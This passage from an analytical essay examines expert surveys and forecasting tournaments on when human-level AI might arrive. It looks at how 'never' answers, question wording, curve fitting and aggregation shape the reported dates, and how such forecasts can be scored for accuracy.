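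- highest: (2 × 100 + 5 × 90 + 21 × 50 + 142 × 10) / 170 ≈ 18.4%

More than half of the gap between these limits comes from the 142 people who gave a year at every mark. Their answers are consistent with any probability of "never" from zero to nearly 10%. One more question, asking for the probability that HLMI will never exist, would have shown which probability they had in mind.

Sutton's 10% lies within this range, but it mainly reflects the risk of catastrophe, which Müller and Bostrom excluded by telling respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". The 28 people who ticked "never" must therefore have had another reason for doubt, unless they ignored the instruction. Without the assumption, the survey's figures would have been higher. If a respondent population averaging between 3.8% and 18.4% also saw a 10% chance of a disruption that ended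 the research for good, its overall average would be between about 13% and 27%.

#### What the averages left out

Müller and Bostrom reported the "never" answers separately and excluded them from the averages. A mean could not have included them, but a median can if "never" is counted as later than every year. Including them would hardly change the median at the 50% mark, where only seven experts ticked "never". At the 90% mark, the middle of all 170 responses falls about 60% of the way through the 142 dates instead of halfway, so the median would probably be later than the reported 2075. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought AI systems would "very likely" reach overall human ability by 2075, but that date reflects only the experts who named a year.

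Another of their results makes it harder to know what respondents meant by "never". Before asking about dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed this should have ticked "never" at all three probability levels, but only two people did. At least 23 of the 30 must have named a year by which HLMI was as likely as not, or left that part blank. Perhaps some of them meant only that no single method would be enough, or clicked every option they found interesting. It would be a mistake to report that 17.8% of experts thought HLMI impossible.

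#### The people who did not answer

Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) responded, and the rate varied widely between the four groups. It was 65% among participants in two AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on general intelligence, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 10% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the responses.

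Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would not respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, they pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three replies. Those three did not expect HLMI especially late, but they are too few to rule the bias out. If 30 of the 379 people who did not respond had answered "never" at every probability level, the lowest average probability of "never" consistent with the answers would have been about 17% instead of 3.8%.

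Other surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists this as a possible weakness. Someone who thinks human-level AI is unachievable has less reason to spend time estimating when it will arrive, and may never have gone into AI.

### Two wordings of the same question

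The largest surveys do not offer a "never" option. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

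Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take until the chance of HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. If people had settled opinions, both methods would give the same curve. Because the wordings were assigned at random, the difference is very unlikely to come from who was in each group.

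The economist's-eye view of a single median hides what the wording does to the end of the curve, where any probability of "never" would be. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the typical answers before any processing:

| Years until HLMI, for a given chance | Median answer | Chance of HLMI, within a given time | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
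| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The median respondent in the first group gives at most a 10% chance that HLMI takes more than 50 years or never arrives, while the median respondent in the second gives a 50% chance that it takes more than 40 years or never arrives. The extra ten years can hardly explain a difference that large. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving assumes that such a year exists, and respondents may name one out of politeness. A list that stops at 40 years may lead respondents to think that 40 years is a long time and that a fairly low probability is still reasonable at the end of it.

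Respondents typed their answers into text fields, so those who thought the chance would never reach 90% had to find a way to enter that, which may explain a few enormous numbers in the data. The median answer for 90% was 50 years, and 85% of people gave 100 years or less, but the average was 457,000 years. If Grace and colleagues divided the 1,714 respondents evenly, about 857 received this wording, and four entries of 100 million years would produce an average close to that. The average answer for 50% was only 1,310 years, so nobody can have entered a number anywhere near 100 million for that question.

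If those four entries mean "never", about 0.5% of respondents gave that answer at the 90% mark, compared with 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Part of this drop may be a real change of opinion over ten years. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents could tick a box for "never", which takes less conviction than inventing a number to stand for it. A doubtful respondent in 2023 might have typed 200 or left the field empty.

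### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues asked another group of 774 people about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

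Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. That makes the question about full automation closer to Sutton's estimate, and some of the gap might reflect the probability that people give to catastrophe. Among those asked about fixed periods, the average chance of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%, and the average chance of full automation within 50 years was 24.7%. Disruption alone could explain this difference only if respondents gave at least a 55% chance (1 − 24.7/54.6) to a disruption that prevents full automation for 50 years, and few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

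Question order is another possible cause. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. After picturing a job that is especially hard to automate, they may have found it easier to imagine centuries of delay. "Every task" is more abstract, and people may have thought mainly of tasks that computers already do fairly well. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

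Both definitions also narrow what "never" could mean, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. If governments permanently banned such machines after laboratories had learned how to build them, HLMI would still have become feasible. The instructions for HLMI therefore exclude catastrophe and probably most kinds of renunciation. That leaves mainly the chance that the task is impossible or too difficult, and Sutton seems to have given that chance little or no weight.

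Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the one for HLMI and omit the later one for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He suggests merging the two sets of answers with equal weight. His preferred method gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

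A merged figure is harder to quote selectively, but averaging two conflicting answers doesn't show which one people would stand by if they noticed the conflict. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". He replies that Grace and colleagues already merge the date and percentage wordings, whose answers differ by a factor of two, so anyone who objects to merging on principle should object to that too.

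### Fitting curves to the answers

To combine answers about different dates and percentages, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a complete curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with adjustable shape and scale. Like Legg's log-normal curve, a gamma curve leaves no probability for "never".

Sutton's estimate shows how much this can matter. A gamma curve that starts in 2015 can pass exactly through both of his points, 25% after 15 years and 50% after 25. But it keeps rising towards 100%, and by 2115 it leaves only about half a percentage point for later arrival and "never" combined, while Sutton gave 10% to "never" alone.

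A gamma curve often can't match all three of a respondent's answers. The fitting procedure chooses the curve with the smallest total of squared errors, and Adamczewski found that this curve often matches two answers well at the expense of the third. The poorly matched answer is always the one for a low or a high probability, never the one for 50%. One respondent expected a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of "later or never" from 10% to about 0.02%.

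A "never" at the 90% mark would usually have little effect on the fitted curve, whatever number replaced it. Suppose someone gives years for 10% and 50% and enters 100 million years for 90%. A curve through the first two points will be at practically 100% after 100 million years, so it misses the third point by only ten percentage points, which is a small error under the fitting procedure.

Adamczewski estimates that this method fits more than 15% of the data extremely poorly. He recommends either a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, or more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the combined forecast, since most of the original fits were acceptable. That is more reassuring about the median year than about "never", because even a curve that passes exactly through someone's 90% point relies on an assumption about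 how to distribute the last 10%, which respondents weren't asked about.

#### Averages and medians of opinion

Once each person has a curve, an analyst has to combine them. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. The choice affects sceptics most. If four out of five forecasters are certain that full automation will be feasible by 2100 and the fifth is certain that it never will be, the average probability is 80% for 2100 and every later year, while the median is 100%, the same as if the sceptic had not taken part.

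Real opinions about full automation are close to this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority's are still low. The average therefore rises very slowly. In his reconstruction of the original method, it reaches 80% in 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI.

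The 2843 date is perhaps the clearest sign of "never" in the survey. Fitting gamma curves may erase a respondent's last 10%, but someone who gives 0% or 1% to every date offered still ends up with a curve that rises only in the remote future. About a fifth of the averaged probability for full automation falls more than 800 years after the survey, and it seems unlikely that many respondents had a definite expectation about the 29th century. Most of that fifth probably comes from people who doubted that full automation would ever be feasible, or who thought it so distant that the difference didn't matter to them.

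Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it partly for convenience. He considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions, so an estimate of 0.1% lowers the result much more than an estimate of 1% does. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. With this method, a single 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the others answered, and a single 100% makes it 100%.

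His strongest recommendation is to show how widely opinions vary. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers still ranged from 25% to 100%. These ranges reflect both disagreement between people and the effects of wording, but either way, "experts expect it by 2073" describes very few of the experts.

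### The survey of December 2024

The most recent survey in the series gives the earliest dates. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation moved from 2116 to 2098, which is still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

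AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it used 1,580. Portfolio explains that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a more complete sample would have an earlier median. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, a long time in a field where the forecast had just moved five years between surveys.

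An earlier median does not show that researchers have become less willing to say "never". The median HLMI date could move from 2047 to 2042 because people who already expected HLMI now expect it sooner, while the doubters' views stay the same. This applies to every shift in the series since 2016.

### Asking whether before asking when

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, deals with part of this problem by splitting the question in two. Its panellists include AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them for the probability that AGI, as judged by a test described below, will exist before 2100. It then asked when they expected AGI to arrive, assuming it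 does so before 2100.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it does arrive before then, the median expert saw a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional estimates by 80% gives the overall probabilities:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
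|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. The institute's heading gives the median forecast as 2050 without stating the condition, which makes the experts' median look about seven years earlier than it was. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

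This multiplication is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. For example, one hypothetical expert is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but gives only a 10% chance that it will come by 2050. A second gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. A third, who expects AGI soon or not at all, answers the same two questions with 30% and 90%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the experts' actual chances for 2050 are 10%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Only the individual answers would show whether anything like this happened in LEAP.

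Panellists disagree enough for this to be possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in an earlier round, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems. Another quarter gave only 30%.

#### What the remaining 20% covers

The remaining 20% in the forecast of LEAP's median expert covers arrival after 2099 as well as "never". It also covers the possibility that a capable system exists but doesn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI. To count, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that met the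 performance standard would not count if it belonged to an army or cost ten times as much as people. A footnote on the same page instead describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster who had that version in mind would presumably give a lower probability of arrival.

The institute also made the test a vote, asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Because a bare majority is enough, the question has a clear answer even if experts never stop arguing, as they have over GPT-6 Astra. But the 80% therefore combines a forecast about machines with a forecast about panellists' opinions of them.

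LEAP had already had problems with questions of this kind. In its first report in 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, among other things, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into weeks. The institute had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. Readers pointed out that the answers were not the panellists' own probabilities for the scenarios.

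A predicted share of votes differs from the probability that a scenario will happen. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario will answer "30%", whether nearly certain of that share or only guessing. The same person may be almost sure that another scenario will get more votes. The winning scenario also only has to fit better than the other two, so its details need not come true. One of LEAP's forecasters admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

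One defender of the original summary called it only slightly inaccurate. Someone who expects many votes for the rapid scenario probably also thinks rapid progress fairly likely, but that is a guess, and the size of the correction is unknown because nobody asked respondents for the probabilities.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because panellists estimate the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of agreement rather than of AGI. A panellist could be 95% sure that a system will meet the definition before 2100, and 85% sure that, if one does, most of the panel will recognise it. If the panel never declares AGI by mistake, that panellist should answer about 81% (0.95 × 0.85). Only five of the remaining 19 points would reflect doubt that the system will exist by then.

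## Whether such estimates can be checked for accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. This is easy to check for a weather forecaster. If she gave a 25% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should have rained on about 50 of them. If it rained on 120, her probabilities were far too low.

Sutton's 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 can't be checked by counting how many of his 25% forecasts came true, because he made only one, and the share will be either 100% or 0%. His figures for 2040 and for "never" hardly help, since they concern the same event. Asking more people wouldn't help either. If a thousand researchers had all given 25% by 2030, the same outcome would settle every forecast, so together they would amount to a single test.

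### Scoring one forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question averages 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by always answering 50%.

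Sutton's estimate of a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 will get a Brier score, where lower is better, of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if it arrives by then and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if it doesn't. In the second case, someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed 1% would score better than Sutton. Sutton's estimate of a 50% chance by 2040 will score 0.25 whether or not it arrives by then.

The reason for squaring is that it rewards honesty. If someone believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the score to expect is

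*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If Sutton really believed his 25%, he should have expected a score of 0.1875. Shading it to 10% in order to seem cautious would have raised that to 0.21. But the difference between 0.1875 and 0.21 would show up only in an average over many forecasts.

Suppose a more sceptical researcher had given only 10% by 2030. To see how strongly the outcome could favour either of them, divide the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

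- no arrival by 2030: 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 in the sceptic's favour
- arrival by 2030: 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 in Sutton's favour

Someone who had found the two figures equally credible should favour the sceptic's by only 55% to 45% if human-level AI did not arrive. Arrival would be more informative, favouring Sutton's by 71% to 29%, but it would still leave plenty of doubt. The odds would reach 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour only if the two disagreed in the same way on 17 unrelated events and none of them happened.

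The 10% for "never" is harder still to score. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, "never" is false, and Sutton scores 0.01 for it, compared with 0.16 for someone who gave it 40%. But no wait is long enough to confirm "never", since human-level AI that hasn't arrived by 2500 could still arrive in 2501. Events can therefore settle the question only in favor of people who expected it to arrive. A long wait would raise Sutton's probability of "never", but that increase follows from his own figures, so it doesn't test them.

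Someone also has to decide whether human-level AI has arrived. If experts disagree about a system in 2030 as they have about GPT-6 Astra, some will score Sutton's estimate at 0.56 and others at 0.06.

### The record of predicted arrival dates

Because the event itself offers so little evidence, researchers have looked for indirect evidence, starting with older predictions of the same event. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for machines with abilities comparable to people's. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year of 50% probability if the forecaster gave one. The dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong.

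The paper became known for a different finding, that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. People seemed to choose dates that were soon enough to be interesting but too distant for the prediction to be proved wrong any time soon.

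But Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their public data had no column for expertise (Grace, 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The 62 "experts" were apparently the entries marked "expert authority", a label for predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Kaj Sotala confirmed the error in a post with the same title (Sotala, 2016) and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

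Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field, using a cleaned-up version of the data:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic, but the table can't show who was more accurate. Every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. Sutton's median of 2040 was 25 years away when he gave it, which is a mild reason to suspect that it was a comfortable number, though the true date might well fall in that range.

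The 15 failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have been too early, even if it arrives the next day. The failures show that those 15 forecasters were too early, but they can't show that people who named later dates share their bias.

The 95 predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, found that three groups account for about 70% of the forecasts in a later version of the collection: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed. He also concluded from histories of the field that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The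 generalization that AI researchers always promise too much would therefore fit the earlier generation better than the later one.

AI Impacts gives two reasons to still expect some bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds, but possibly still fairly informative.

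Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI faces a unique problem and may not live to learn whether the forecast was right. This is a good reason to doubt the precision of any predicted date, including Sutton's, but it doesn't imply that the dates are too early or too late.

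### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter forecasts provide the feedback that arrival dates lack. The 2016 survey by AI Impacts asked researchers when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning at poker. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a laboratory to carry out anything that had become feasible, so he took the probability that the experts had given for 5.5 years after the survey. Grouping his verdicts by that probability gives:

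| Median expert's probability | Tasks | Tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50 to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The experts' probabilities implied about nine successes, and Levermore counted ten. The share of tasks achieved rises with the predicted probability roughly as it should, but the upper two rows, with seven tasks and one task, have too few to establish calibration. The average Brier score was 0.21.

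That is slightly better than 0.25. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore thought his method unfair to the experts because it rounded most of their probabilities down. Drawing straight lines between their stated figures instead gives 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. The experts evidently judged the overall pace well, which matters most for estimating arrival dates.

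Levermore also tried altering the forecasts. Making every date 1.5 times as distant worsened the score to 0.27, and making it 1.5 times as close worsened it to 0.29. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than the average over all shuffles, which would be about 0.27. The real forecasts still did better than that average, so the experts had some idea of which tasks were easier.

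A score like this depends heavily on who judges whether AI has achieved each task. Levermore's original figure was 0.19, according to a correction on the version published by Rethink Priorities, where he worked. He had changed his mind about two tasks: beating the best players of the video game StarCraft, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The experts had given StarCraft 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI achieved it, so the whole change came from the other task. If he had also accepted that AI could write a good high-school essay, as the blogger Scott Alexander did, the score would have been 0.24.

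In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the years in which AI achieved the tasks with the dates by which experts had given it a 50% chance of doing so. The experts' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. He was impressed until he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly different group of researchers the same questions. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than that survey's median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

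AI had already achieved some of those tasks before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median expert in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already achieved, and so interpreted the task more strictly. That explanation doesn't apply to the five tasks that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey. The experts' median forecasts for those tasks ranged from four to ten years.

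Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, regardless of when they are asked. If a fairly hard problem is solved in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will have been off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. Between the surveys in those two years, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years, as it would if respondents always gave the same number of years. The good result of 2016 may therefore have been partly luck. Sutton doesn't fit this pattern, because his dates stayed the same between 2015 and 2025. If he had kept the same number of years instead, his date for even odds would have moved to 2050.

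#### The tournament of 2022

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers over four months in 2022. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

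By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
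| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so one big surprise about language models could have produced them all. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000.

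Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that experts forecast better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

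One tournament question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, closes in the same year as Sutton's first figure. The median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI experts, only five of whom answered. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 1.09 times the probability the experts did (99% against 91%), which would be very weak evidence that they were more accurate.

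Some forecasts are inconsistent, which can be checked without waiting for the outcome. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median was a 3.8% chance that, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed its previous record by more than 15%, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Both pairs are impossible, because the probability that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Sutton's figures are consistent, but they cover only two dates and the chance of never, which left little room for inconsistency.

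#### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
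|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much more accurate than those of 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld, overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, and were almost exact on the other two benchmarks. The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

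Forecasters were less accurate on questions other than the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even the more bullish forecasters would have predicted only about $19 billion with a correct one. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

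Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy, but these were the survey's yes-or-no questions, the type most similar to "human-level AI by 2030".

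Epoch AI also compared people according to when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few participants had long timelines. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so Sutton's median would have been among the latest in the sample. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how accurate people are if they expect HLMI in 2080 or never.

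One forecast by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, can be checked at the end of 2026. LEAP was asked about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', so these forecasts will probably prove too low as well.

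#### The Go projection

One projection in Sutton's slides can now be checked, the trend line for computer Go. Sutton based it on the steady improvement of Go programs since the mid-2000s, when they adopted Monte Carlo search, which evaluates a move by playing out many random continuations. Extending the line gave a computer world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo's wins came in 2016 and 2017.

The trend gave the wrong date because DeepMind changed the method, combining the search with deep neural networks. Sutton's slides described how such networks had recently become the dominant method in image recognition, but the trend line couldn't reflect that. A single projection without a probability can't establish whether Sutton is well calibrated, but this one shows how far off a sensible extrapolation can be when researchers find a better technique.

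### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The dates people gave for human-level AI before the 1980s were too early, and the errors in the 2016 survey were balanced between too early and too late. Since 2022, forecasters who were wrong about AI abilities have mostly underestimated progress, with software repair as the main exception. If they keep underestimating it, their dates for human-level AI may now be too late.

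The argument for that conclusion is that the time until arrival depends on how far AI has to go and how fast it is moving, and benchmarks measure the speed. Someone who thinks AI has twenty steps left and expects one step a year, but then sees it take two a year, should cut their estimate from twenty years to ten. Levermore adds that there is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another. If so, a good record of predicting benchmark results is a reason to take someone's arrival date more seriously.

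However, nobody knows how many steps are left. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about the date by more than a decade, and Epoch AI traces a crucial part of this to how they interpret benchmarks. Someone who expects a late date may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores bring AI only a little closer to doing everything people do. For instance, the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and provide quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. On this view, a surprisingly high score shows that the benchmark was easier than people thought, and human-level AI is hardly any closer.

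Epoch AI's comparison modestly supports that view. People who expected HLMI later did no worse on the 2025 questions, as we would expect if their later dates didn't come from misjudging the speed of progress. But the range of dates was narrow, and the test covered only one year.

The participants were unusually bullish about AI and still underestimated revenue by almost half. This is good evidence against the view that progress is confined to tests, since customers don't pay for benchmark scores. It doesn't settle how much is missing, because a company can double its revenue by selling the same abilities to twice as many customers. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are some evidence against his claim about usefulness.

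Distance in time causes a separate problem, because a forecast for next year mostly tests whether a trend will last another year. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts for 2017 and got 0.22. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that he did best on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a field seemed. Forecasters of human-level AI in 2040 have no comparable series of numbers to extrapolate from.

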